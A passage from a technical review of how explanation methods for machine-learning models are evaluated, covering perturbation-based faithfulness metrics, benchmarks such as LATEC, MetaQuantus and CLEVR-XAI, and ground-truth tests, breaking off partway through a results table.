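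The definition is strict, because an explanation gets no credit for making some models less likely without excluding them. The theorems also apply only to tabular data, and Günther and colleagues do not claim that an informative explanation is necessarily a good one. Their results still pose a problem for any score based only on the model and the explanation. The same SHAP values can inform a developer who knows that the tree is shallow, but give an applicant who does not know this no information about how the model treats anyone else. A program with no information about the reader would give the explanation the same score in both cases.

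### Formalising the question first

Many researchers reply that the problem is vague questions, not measurement itself. In the example of the two banks, "how important was her income?" has no single answer, but "would the model still approve her without it?" does, and a program can find it by running the model once.

In reply to their own theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that a user who wants to know whether a model responds to a feature should try many different values of the feature and watch the output. Suppose the output can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in the feature, and the user is looking for an effect of at least *ε* within a distance *δ*. After *n* random trials, the test never reports an effect that is not there, and it finds a real one with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2*ε*/*Lδ*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. The number of trials needed rises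 exponentially with the number of features that may act together. For ten such features, they estimate that about 20,000 trials would detect an effect more than 90% of the time.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers usually invent an algorithm first and then treat whatever it produces as the definition of importance. They propose that the whole field instead start with what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it, both by mathematical analysis and on data with known answers. Robustness and other secondary qualities would be assessed last.

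Their main example shows why the question an explanation should answer needs to be stated. Suppose a disease affects blood pressure, which also rises with age, but age has nothing to do with the disease. A good model will use the patient's age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age is then a "suppressor variable", which improves the prediction without being linked to the disease. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several other popular methods can assign importance to such variables. Faithfulness metrics do not detect this, because removing age makes the predictions worse.

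Whether the attribution is wrong depends on what it is used for. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know that the model uses age, but the attribution would mislead a doctor looking for risk factors. For purposes like the doctor's, Haufe and colleagues propose a formal requirement that a method give importance only to features statistically associated with the outcome. They conclude that no single explanation can at once serve a regulator checking for discrimination, a doctor worried about misleading correlations and a developer simplifying a model.

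Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, takes a similar approach using standard statistics. If researchers define an explanation as a precise quantity, such as the expected change in the output when someone alters one input, they can measure its quality by the error in estimating that quantity. They can also calculate a margin of error and test the method on simulated data where they know the true value. Ghidini argues that this would remove the need for human studies of correctness, but concedes that it would not show whether an explanation is useful or what its purpose should be. In the example of the two banks, a program could calculate all three measures of importance without error, but this would not show which one the applicant needed.

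Few researchers have taken this advice. *Position* used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. The model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample of checks. In the accompanying survey, 15 of the 34 respondents said not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a problem in their work.

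### How much automation and generality remain

Formalising the question still allows automation in the strict sense, because people have to choose the question only once. This suits a company that must answer the same question about thousands of decisions.

Some questions cannot be answered even when they are stated precisely. An applicant may want to know whether saving more would make her less likely to default, as well as whether it would change the model's output. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that recommending such actions generally requires complete knowledge of the causes at work, which observational data cannot provide. They also accept that a formalisation cannot be formally validated. Experts and users have to settle by discussion whether a definition captures what users meant, so human judgement is still needed, but at an earlier stage.

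Generality is harder to achieve. A score of 0.9 for identifying necessary inputs and a score of 0.9 for identifying sufficient ones measure different things, and the mathematics gives no way to weigh one against the other. A program that took the question as an extra input could handle many uses, but someone would still have to define and validate a measure for each question. Haufe and colleagues expect "diverse use-case-dependent notions of explanation correctness" and regard this as progress. *Position* also argues against a single universal benchmark, and recommends testing whether properties such as stability are valuable for each task.

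The theorems only limit what anyone can guarantee for every model in a broad class. A metric without such a guarantee may still work well on the models people use. If metrics do work well on those models, different metrics for the same property should at least tend to agree when researchers run them on the same explanations.

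## Experiments that run many metrics on the same explanations

The largest experiments on metrics apply them to feature attributions of images, usually shown as heatmaps. A program can test a heatmap by changing pixels and rerunning the model, and most faithfulness metrics do some version of this.

### How programs calculate the common metrics

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a photograph shows a dog. The photograph has four patches: the dog's head, its body, some grass and some sky. Explanation A gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Explanation B ranks the patches in the opposite order.

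To draw a deletion curve, a program replaces the top-ranked patch with grey and records the model's new confidence that the picture shows a dog. It repeats this for each remaining patch in ranked order until the whole picture is grey.

| Patches replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A (head first) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Explanation B (sky first) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.675 |

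The score is the area under the curve. If *ŷᵢ* is the confidence at point *i* on the curve and *pᵢ* is the share of the image replaced by then,

area = Σ ½ (*ŷᵢ* + *ŷᵢ₊₁*) (*pᵢ₊₁* − *pᵢ*)

For explanation A, the area is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30. A smaller area is better, because confidence should drop sharply early on if the explanation ranks the patches correctly. Pixel flipping, an older metric, does the same with single pixels or small groups of pixels.

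An insertion curve starts from a blank or heavily blurred picture and restores the top-ranked patches first, so a larger area under it is better. With grey as the starting point, explanation A's curve runs 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and has an area of 0.675.

Faithfulness correlation ignores the ranking and tests the weights themselves. The program picks many random sets of patches, *S*, and replaces each set in turn. It then calculates the correlation, across all the sets, between the total weight of the patches and the fall in the model's output:

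corr ( Σ*ᵢ*∈*S* *eᵢ* , *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *S* replaced) )

In the example, replacing the head and body (total weight 0.8) lowers confidence by 0.7, replacing the body and grass (0.4) lowers it by 0.4, and replacing the grass and sky (0.1) lowers it by 0.1. The correlation between the total weight and the drop in confidence is above 0.99.

Maximum sensitivity measures stability. The program adds small random changes *δ* to the image, no larger than a chosen limit *ε*, computes a new explanation each time and keeps the biggest difference it finds:

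max ‖*e*(*x* + *δ*) − *e*(*x*)‖ / ‖*x*‖, where ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Lower is better. A heatmap that was identical for every image would score a perfect zero.

Sparseness measures compactness using the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With the *D* weights made positive and sorted from smallest to largest,

sparseness = Σ (2*i* − *D* − 1) *eᵢ* / (*D* Σ *eᵢ*)

An explanation with equal weights scores 0. Explanation A scores 1.7 / 3.6 = 0.47, and one with all its weight on the head would score 0.75, the maximum for four patches. The calculation doesn't involve running the model, so it cannot show whether the explanation is true.

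### Why removing parts of an input can mislead

A photograph with a grey square in place of the dog's head is unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's confidence may fall because the head mattered or because the picture is now unnatural, and the deletion curve looks the same either way. Gipiškis and Kurasova point out that an explanation method could therefore improve its score, without giving more faithful explanations, by highlighting the pixels whose removal makes the picture most unnatural.

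Redundant features cause the opposite error. Removing one of them changes the model's output little, as with the applicant whose low balance and low savings were each enough for a refusal. An explanation that correctly ranks the removed feature highest therefore gets a poor deletion score.

The replacement value matters too. Black may be a reasonable replacement for pixels in a holiday photograph, but *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) notes that it may leave the model's output unchanged on images with a black background. Other researchers use random noise, blurring or the image's average colour, each of which removes a different amount of information.

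### Retraining the model, and later repairs

One way to stop altered images from being strange is to train a model on them. The metric ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and works as follows:

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked pixels, say 30% of them, with a constant value.
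3. Train a new model on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better score, because the explanations found the pixels that carried the information.
5. Repeat this for other percentages and other explanation methods.

On artificial data with known informative features, accuracy did not fall until removal reached those features, as it should. But ROAR takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal percentages, with three training runs for each combination. These 120 runs used a set of small images, and repeating them on ImageNet, a much larger collection, would have taken too much computation.

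ROAR also tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose the original model recognised dogs only by their heads. A new model trained on images with the heads removed can learn to use the paws instead, so accuracy may stay high even though the explanation correctly identified the head as what the original model used. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that if several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed.

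Rong and colleagues found another flaw in 2022. The outline of the missing pixels can itself reveal the answer, for example when the hole is shaped like a bird. Their metric, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the gap with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the outline harder to detect. It also doesn't require retraining the model.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model once on images with random parts missing. This adapts the model to missing parts without using the explanations being tested. The metric then removes only a random portion of the top-ranked pixels, so that the test images resemble those used in fine-tuning. The researchers tested the metric by degrading good explanations by known amounts, and it recovered the correct order better than earlier metrics.

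These repairs deal with strange images, leaking outlines and heavy computation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; 2026 version) identifies a bias that at least one of them leaves in place. The researchers blurred heatmaps before scoring them. Blurring uses no information about the model or the image, so it cannot add any about how the model works. It still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, although some gains were small. The researchers did not test F-Fidelity.

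The reason appears to be the shape of what gets removed. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs without using any explanation. The retrained model classified 71% of the birds correctly when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. ROAR therefore rates the rectangle as a far better explanation, although neither contains any information about the model. Across the explanation methods they tested, a measure of heatmap blurriness accounted for 82–95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

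Blurring sometimes improves a noisy heatmap by averaging out errors, which may explain some of the gains in ROAR scores, but it cannot explain the results for the rectangles. Song and colleagues also prove that a score can improve even when the explanations lose all information about the model. In their example, an image has two pixels, and its correct label always equals the first. The original explanations report which of the two pixels the model relied on. An explanation that always points to the first pixel reveals nothing about the model, but it gets a better score because removing that pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label.

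They still consider ROAR and ROAD usable, as long as researchers also report how blurry each method's heatmaps are. Their experiments used only images, where neighbouring pixels carry similar information, and the bias may take another form in text or tables.

### LATEC: 17 methods and 20 metrics

If several imperfect metrics agreed, their separate flaws might not matter much. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a benchmark called LATEC. It applies 17 heatmap methods to flat images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects recorded as sets of points in space), with three datasets and three model designs for each kind of data. It then scores the heatmaps with 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, 6 stability and 3 compactness.

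Some methods do not work on every model or kind of data, which leaves 7,560 combinations of dataset, model, method and metric. The researchers calculated 50 scores for each, or 378,000 in total. Because the raw scores have no common scale, the researchers compared ranks instead. Each metric ranks all the methods from best to worst, and two metrics agree about a method if they rank it similarly.

To decide how much agreement counted as real, they used Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of numbers. For each combination of method, property, dataset and model, they tested whether the different metrics' ranks were significantly less spread out than random ranks. They set the significance level at 10%, so random ranks would pass about one time in ten.

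On flat images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases about Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which all approximate Shapley values. For four other methods (Occlusion, Input × Gradient, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT), they agreed in only about 27% of cases, and even that figure is partly due to the three compactness metrics, which hardly ever disagreed. The metrics never agreed significantly more than chance on the faithfulness of Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the effect.

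The table shows how some of the faithfulness metrics ranked three of the 17 methods on flat images, with 1 being the best. LRP Attention is a method for transformer models, the design behind most current language models.

| Faithfulness metric | Occlusion | Kernel SHAP | LRP Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 2 | 13 | 16 |
| Region perturbation | 3 | 17 | 1 |
| Insertion | 12 | 16 | 4 |
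| Deletion | 15 | 16 | 6 |
| ROAD | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | 10 | 8 | 17 |

A researcher who reported only faithfulness correlation would recommend Occlusion and reject LRP Attention, while one who reported only deletion would do the reverse. The faithfulness metrics are more consistent on Kernel SHAP, which nine of the 11 rank in the bottom five.

Klein and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to similarities between metrics and methods. Region perturbation replaces whole blocks of the image, which is almost what Occlusion does to produce an explanation, so the metric favours Occlusion. Occlusion does worse on metrics that remove a few pixels at a time because it cannot distinguish pixels within a block. Metrics that work alike also tend to agree, so three faithfulness scores in a study could provide little more information than one. ROAD's rankings were negatively correlated with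 those of the older metrics whose faults it was meant to correct. This would be expected if the correction matters, but it could also mean that ROAD has faults of its own, and the rankings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Metrics can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Klein and colleagues think this happened with the three compactness metrics, which agreed almost perfectly. All three treat each pixel separately and ignore its position. As the sparseness formula shows, scattering the same weights at random across the picture would not change the score. Heatmaps with a few isolated dots therefore score better than those with one smooth patch over the relevant object, although people would probably find the patch simpler. The researchers suspect that this matters less for the tiny images on which the metrics' inventors first tested them. They recommend either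 new metrics or studies with people.

To get a ranking despite the disagreements, Klein and colleagues take the median score for each dataset and model, average these medians, and rank the methods separately for each metric. They then report the mean and median of each method's ranks together with the standard deviation, so that readers can see whether a middling average reflects agreement or a mixture of very high and very low ranks. This avoids averaging raw scores that have different units, but a flawed metric still gets the same vote as a sound one. (Later work on weighted scores tries to correct this.)

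Under this scheme, Expected Gradients was consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability, but it came last of all 17 methods for compactness on 2D images. Within one kind of data, rankings changed little between datasets or model designs, so results may be reusable there, but rankings changed a great deal between kinds of data. For example, LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model around each prediction, came last on five of the 11 faithfulness metrics for 2D images and first on three of them for point clouds.

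Scores are even harder to compare across tasks than ranks. When most of an image is missing, a model's confidence settles at about 50% if it chooses between two classes, but can fall close to zero if it chooses among many. The area under the deletion curve is therefore larger for two-class tasks, regardless of the quality of the explanations. LATEC also compares methods only with one another, so the top-ranked method could still be unfaithful.

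### Testing the metrics with noise and disruption

When two metrics disagree, at least one may be unreliable. Hedström and colleagues designed a tool called MetaQuantus to find unreliable metrics through two tests.

The noise resilience test adds noise to the image or adjusts the model's internal numbers, but too slightly to alter the predicted class. A metric should then give similar scores and rank the explanation methods in the same order. The reactivity test makes a change large enough to alter the predicted class, and the scores should then be clearly different and worse than before. Each test yields two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the distribution of scores and one for their order, and the overall result is the average of all four.

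Hedström and colleagues applied these tests to ten metrics on four image datasets. The table shows some of their ImageNet results, averaged over changes to the image and to the model.

| Metric | Property | Ranks unchanged by slight noise | Scores made worse by disruption | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness | 34% | 51% | 0.48 |
| Pixel flipping | Faithfulness | 71% | 72% | 0.70 |
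| Maximum sensitivity | Stability | 93% | 23% | 0.61 |
| Sparseness | Compactness | 87% | 53% | 0.64 |
| Entropy | Compactness | 100% | 17% | 0.56 |
| Parameter randomisation | Dependence on the model | 96% | 63% | 0.70 |

No metric came close to 1, although Hedström and colleagues did not expect a perfect score for the reaction to disruption. After a change that did not affect the model's decision, faithfulness correlation ranked the explanation methods no more consistently than chance. Its figure was 34%, and shuffling the names of the three methods at random leaves a third of them in place on average. Entropy is another measure of how widely an explanation spreads its weights. Its ranking never changed, but it rarely gave a worse score when the explanation had lost its basis.

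Across all four datasets, the stability and randomisation metrics did best and the compactness metrics did worst. Scores from metrics that check whether a heatmap falls on the right object changed too little under disruption, probably because a large object overlaps much of the heatmap even when the heatmap is nonsense. Hedström and colleagues still advise against dropping the faithfulness metrics, because the more consistent alternatives measure less important properties.

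Passing both tests would show that a metric is reliable, but not that it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a metric that returned only the model's confidence in its original prediction would contain no information about the explanation. It would still do well on both tests, because slight noise would barely change the score and disruption would lower it.

### The dispute over randomising the model

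Parameter randomisation did about as well as any metric in the ImageNet tests, but researchers disagree about what it measures. The test, which comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), scrambles a trained model's internal numbers, often layer by layer starting from the output, and compares the heatmaps from before and after. A high correlation between them is a bad sign. Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same heatmaps for a scrambled network. These heatmaps looked convincing largely because they traced the edges of objects, which a program can do without a trained model.

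Critics have questioned whether the test properly detects an explanation's dependence on the model, but they have not disputed that explanations should depend on it. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), replying to a companion paper, showed that Integrated Gradients appeared to fail because the analysis ignored whether each pixel's weight was positive or negative and included pixels whose weight was zero by design. With both problems corrected, the heatmaps from the trained and random networks were uncorrelated.

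Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the images could make an accurate method appear to fail. If the object stands out against an empty background, a trained model and a random one may both respond to the same pixels, so accurate heatmaps of the two would look alike. On tasks they designed to avoid this, they found that some of the original conclusions did not hold.

Binder and colleagues (2022) made the most serious criticism of the test. They showed that scrambling a network from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact, and that strong signals from those layers tend to stay strong on the way up. A faithful explanation of the scrambled model should therefore still partly resemble the original explanation, but the test gives it a worse score for doing so. They also showed that heatmaps of uninformative noise can get excellent scores because noise correlates with nothing, so the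 test can rank a useless method above a faithful one.

Wickstrøm and colleagues cite further work showing that the result depends on the order of scrambling the layers, how the heatmaps are scaled and how their similarity is measured. The test is still useful for flagging problems. The criticisms apply mainly to using it for ranking, where a lower correlation always counts as better.

### Choosing settings to favour a method

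To use a faithfulness metric, a researcher must choose settings such as how many pixels to remove at a time, what to replace them with and whether to rescale the weights first. Without correct explanations to check against, nobody can show that one reasonable choice is better than another. Wickstrøm and colleagues studied what happens if a researcher picks the settings that give the result they want.

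One experiment used deletion curves to score three explanation methods on four image datasets. The methods were layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer; Saliency, which uses the slope of the model's output with respect to its input; and Kernel SHAP. The scoring settings came from published papers and included three step sizes and three kinds of replacement (two kinds of random noise, and blurring), each with or without rescaling. A reviewer would probably accept any of the 18 resulting combinations.

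On handwritten digits, changing only the replacement from noise to blurring moved LRP from last place to first. On medical images for diagnosing pneumonia, each of the three methods ranked first under some settings (see the table; lower is better).

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | **43.5** | 47.4 | 45.3 |
| Saliency | 25.9 | **19.6** | 20.0 |
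| Kernel SHAP | 26.4 | 20.0 | **19.6** |

Some of the winning margins are small, and on ImageNet, Saliency ranked first under every choice of settings in this exercise. The researchers also improved LRP's score on handwritten digits from 25.2 to 7.9 by choosing settings for that method alone. Part of that drop is probably arithmetic, since their scores appear to grow with the number of steps in the curve. The reversals in the table can't be explained this way, because all three methods in a row share the same settings.

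A researcher who tries a few settings for a metric and keeps those that give "sensible" results may favour one explanation method without noticing. Klein and colleagues, for example, adjusted a metric's settings if its scores did not distinguish between the methods, although they stopped adjusting them before ranking the methods.

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and averages the ranks. Under one common combination, Saliency was the best method on three of the four datasets. In the averaged ranking, it was the worst on all four, while LRP and Kernel SHAP were almost tied for first.

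The average is much harder to manipulate than a single score, but it takes far more computing. A method's average also depends on which other methods the study includes, so results from different studies cannot be compared. Someone also has to decide which settings are acceptable, and could choose them to favour a particular method. Averaging shows which method wins most often, but not whether the settings where it wins measure faithfulness. To find that out, researchers need cases where they already know what the model used.

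## Tests on data and models where the right explanation is known

Researchers can test an explanation method or a metric by building a case in which they already know the right explanation. That explanation can come from three sources, and each requires an assumption.

| Source of the answer | What researchers know | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data with a planted cause | Which features determined the correct label | The model learned to use those features |
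| A transparent model | Which steps the model carried out | Those steps translate into the kind of importance that the explanation reports |
| Human annotations | Where people think the evidence lies | The model uses the same evidence |

Suppose a researcher invents data on loan applicants and lets only the account balance decide who defaults. If income rises with balance in the data, a model may learn to use income instead and predict default almost as well. An accurate explanation of that model would name income, but a test that treats balance as the right answer would mark it wrong. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore separate the features that produced the labels from those that influence the model's output, and score explanations only against the latter. Researchers can safely treat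 the feature that produced the labels as the right answer only if they have made sure the model couldn't predict the labels from other features, or have checked directly which features it uses.

Testing explanations against human annotations requires the stronger assumption that the model uses the regions people mark. Stefanowski describes image classifiers that consistently labelled people wearing neckties as not smiling. Someone asked to mark the evidence for a smile would outline the mouth. A faithful heatmap would highlight the necktie and score badly, while a heatmap of the mouth would score well despite hiding the fault. Agreement with annotations therefore measures plausibility, and it is evidence of faithfulness only if separate evidence shows that the model uses the annotated region.

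### CLEVR-XAI: questions about coloured shapes

In ordinary photographs, a classifier can often guess the object from the background. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, cite classifiers that miss a cow on a beach and report a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. They also note that the main object tends to be in the middle, so a rule that always points to the centre does well on tests of whether an explanation locates the object.

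Their own test uses 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 shapes on a plain grey surface. A neural network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the program that wrote the question also records which pixels belong to the sphere. The heatmap should put its weight there. If *Rᵢ* is the weight of pixel *i*, made positive,

mass accuracy = Σ *Rᵢ* over the target's pixels / Σ *Rᵢ* over the whole image

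Rank accuracy is the share of the *K* top-ranked pixels that fall inside the target, where *K* is the number of pixels in the target. It depends only on how the pixels rank, not on the size of their weights. The table shows some of the results on 39,761 simple questions, counting only those the network answered correctly.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Mass accuracy, large targets only | Rank accuracy |
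|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Gradient (the model's slope) | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Grad-CAM computes a coarse map from one of the network's last layers and enlarges it to fit the image, which probably explains part of its low score on small objects. Some of the improvement on large targets comes from how the score is calculated, since even a uniform heatmap would get a score equal to the fraction of the image that the target covers.

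The network could still have used something other than the target, such as its shadow. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions about colour, which can only be answered from the object itself. The scores of the best methods hardly changed, which supports the choice of target. A smaller doubt is that LRP put 96% of its weight on objects of some kind but only 85% on the target. The other 11 percentage points may be errors, or the network may have compared the sphere with its neighbours.

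These results contradict the randomisation tests, which Guided Backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation put 72% of its weight on objects and 58% on the target alone, so it often picked out the right object. If it only traced edges, it should have highlighted every shape in the scene. Arras and colleagues suspect that scrambling a model takes the test too far from the prediction that needs explaining.

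The scores are also best cases, because the researchers chose each method's settings, and one of ten ways to combine the colour channels, based on results from this same test. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 when its baseline was the average colour of the images but 0.27 with a black baseline, which its inventors had used. Someone explaining a model in practice doesn't know the right explanation, so they can't choose between baselines this way.

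### FunnyBirds: removing parts and watching the model

Another way to find out what a model uses is to change the input and see what happens. Perturbation metrics do this too, but they produce unnatural images. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided the problem by drawing 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A program can redraw any bird without its beak, and the training images include birds with missing parts, so such a bird is nothing new to the model. The true importance of part *j* is then the fall in the model's score for the species:

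*gⱼ* = *f(x)* − *f(x* without part *j)*

To compare different kinds of explanation, Hesse and colleagues convert each into importance scores for the five parts. For a heatmap, they add up the weights inside each part. They can do something similar for ProtoPNet, a network whose explanations match patches of the image to patches of training images. This conversion is a step towards a general measure, but they warn that there may be no single correct way to do it and that comparisons between types of explanation need caution.

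Researchers tested 24 combinations of model and explanation method for completeness, correctness and contrastivity. Every combination was weak on correctness, measured as the correlation between a method's ranking of the parts by importance and the true ranking. The methods usually found the important areas but could not reliably rank them by importance. How the methods compared with each other also changed from one network design to another.

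BagNet, a network that processes small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, got the highest overall score. The researchers suggest that a heatmap suits such a model unusually well. Measuring importance by removing one part at a time suits it too, because this method is based on the assumption that each part contributes separately. Several different sets of parts can be enough to identify a species, so removing one part may change little, as with the hypothetical bank that accepts either income or savings. FunnyBirds therefore also tests whole sets of parts, by keeping or deleting everything that an explanation marks as important.

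### The same idea for silhouettes, time series and tables

The 2026 framework by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extends this design to time series and tables. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then made each silhouette a time series by recording the distance from its centre to each point on its outline. Removing a wing changes a stretch of the series. For tables, they generated about four million rows with three features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and defined a feature's importance as the change in the model's output when the feature falls by one step.

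The table shows how closely some of the methods matched the true importance. The score is Σ min(*eⱼ*, *gⱼ*), the overlap between the two sets of weights, where 1 is a perfect match. RISE hides random parts of the input and averages the effects.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
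| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

No method did well on everything, and the researchers conclude that none can be expected to. The near-perfect 0.98 is largely due to importance being defined as the change in output over one tiny step. That change is almost the same as the slope, which Gradient calculates. Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP compared each row with a baseline of zeros, which measures a different kind of importance, so their lower scores do not show that they measured it badly.

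Kernel SHAP's score of 0.01 on time series may also have a practical cause. The researchers suspect that treating each of up to 1,251 points in time as a separate feature contributed to it, as did using only a small set of background examples to save computation.

Even when the right explanation is known, someone has to choose how to compare it with the explanation being tested. On silhouettes, LIME had the worst overlap of the six methods tested. But it had the best result on a second measure, based on whether relevant pixels outrank randomly chosen ones, scoring 0.93 while Gradient scored 0.50, the same as guessing. LIME first divided the picture into regions, which separated the bird from the background, but then gave the wrong weights to the bird's parts.

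### Transparent models as an answer key

If a model is simple enough to read, researchers can take the right explanation directly from it. Riccardo Guidotti did this in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (2021), using artificial classifiers made of rules instead of trained models. This approach works only for explanation methods that rely on inputs and outputs, because these classifiers have no internal layers to examine.

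According to Stefanowski, rule-based explanation methods failed to recover all the features in the true rules as the number of features grew. Methods that assign importance to features missed some relevant ones and gave others the wrong weight. Guidotti also found that a surrogate could imitate a model's predictions closely and still give the wrong reasons. In lending, for example, a surrogate based on income could agree with a model based on savings for nearly every applicant, because the two usually rise together. Agreement between predictions, a common faithfulness metric for surrogates, would not reveal the mistake.

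Researchers can use transparent models to test metrics as well as explanation methods. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on images of circles, squares and crosses. A tree checks one pixel after another until it reaches a prediction, so the researchers could list the pixels it had checked. They treated this list, with a weight for each pixel, as a perfect explanation and ran four faithfulness metrics on it. One set of 2,000 test images had black backgrounds, and the other had photographs of textures as backgrounds.

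| Metric | Score they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

None of the four metrics gave the expected score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none is reliable enough for real use. They attribute this to the unnatural images that the metrics create, which are a bigger problem on textures than on black backgrounds.

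The result is weaker than it looks, because only the list of pixels was certain to be right. The weights came from how well each check had sorted the training images, while the metrics compare weights with changes in the output for one image. Changing one pixel can also send the tree down a different branch, so the pixels do not have separate effects that add up. Region perturbation, which averages how far the output falls, may also be unable to reach 1. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from a mismatch between two definitions of importance. That mismatch does not explain the instability, because the researchers read the explanations off both trees in the same way and faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30 when the background changed. A bank that saw a score of 0.30 could not tell whether the explanation was bad or the data had lowered the score.

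### One target drawn in four ways

When the right explanation is a place in an image, someone also has to decide how to mark it. A radiologist can shade a tumour, trace its edge, draw a box around it or put a dot in its middle. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) tested how much this choice and the choice of metric matter.

The two most familiar metrics are overlap, also called intersection over union, and the pointing game. Let *aᵢ* be the weight of pixel *i*, *hᵢ* be 1 if the explanation highlights the pixel and 0 if not, and *gᵢ* be 1 if the pixel belongs to the target and 0 if not.

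overlap = Σ *hᵢgᵢ* / Σ (*hᵢ* + *gᵢ* − *hᵢgᵢ*)

pointing game = 1 if the pixel with the largest *aᵢ* is in the target, and 0 otherwise

Here are two explanations of the same 16-pixel image. The target is the four pixels in bold.

| A | | | | | B | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | **0.6** | **0.6** | 0.9 | | 0 | **0.9** | **0** | 0 |
| 0 | **0.6** | **0.6** | 0 | | 0 | **0** | **0** | 0 |
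| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Explanation A highlights five pixels, including all four in the target, so its overlap is 4/5 = 0.8. But its largest weight is just outside the target, so it scores 0 in the pointing game. Explanation B highlights only the target's top left pixel, so its overlap is 1/4 = 0.25 and it scores 1 in the pointing game. If the annotator had marked the target with a dot on that pixel, the overlap would be 1/5 = 0.2 for A and 1 for B. Redrawing the target would reverse their order by overlap, even though the explanations and the object are the same.

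Karagoz and colleagues studied five families of metrics:

- Overlap.
- The pointing game.
- The share of the explanation inside the target, which is the same as mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI when it uses the weights.
- The share outside the target. This is 1 minus the share inside, so they left it out of the rankings.
- Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart the explanation and the target are.

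Each metric has a soft version, which uses all the weights, and a hard version, which for most metrics keeps only the top-ranked pixels (the top 10% in the main comparison) and treats them equally. Soft overlap is Σ min(*aᵢ*, *gᵢ*) / Σ max(*aᵢ*, *gᵢ*). The soft pointing game raises each weight to a power, so that the highest weights dominate, and then calculates the share inside the target.

The researchers applied these metrics to four explanation methods on four datasets: flat shapes, three-dimensional shapes, brain MRI slices and chest CT scans. They put the metrics on a common scale and averaged them separately for each way of drawing the target. The table shows which method had the highest average. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse map by the finer map from Guided Backpropagation.

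| Data | Version | Region | Boundary | Box | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
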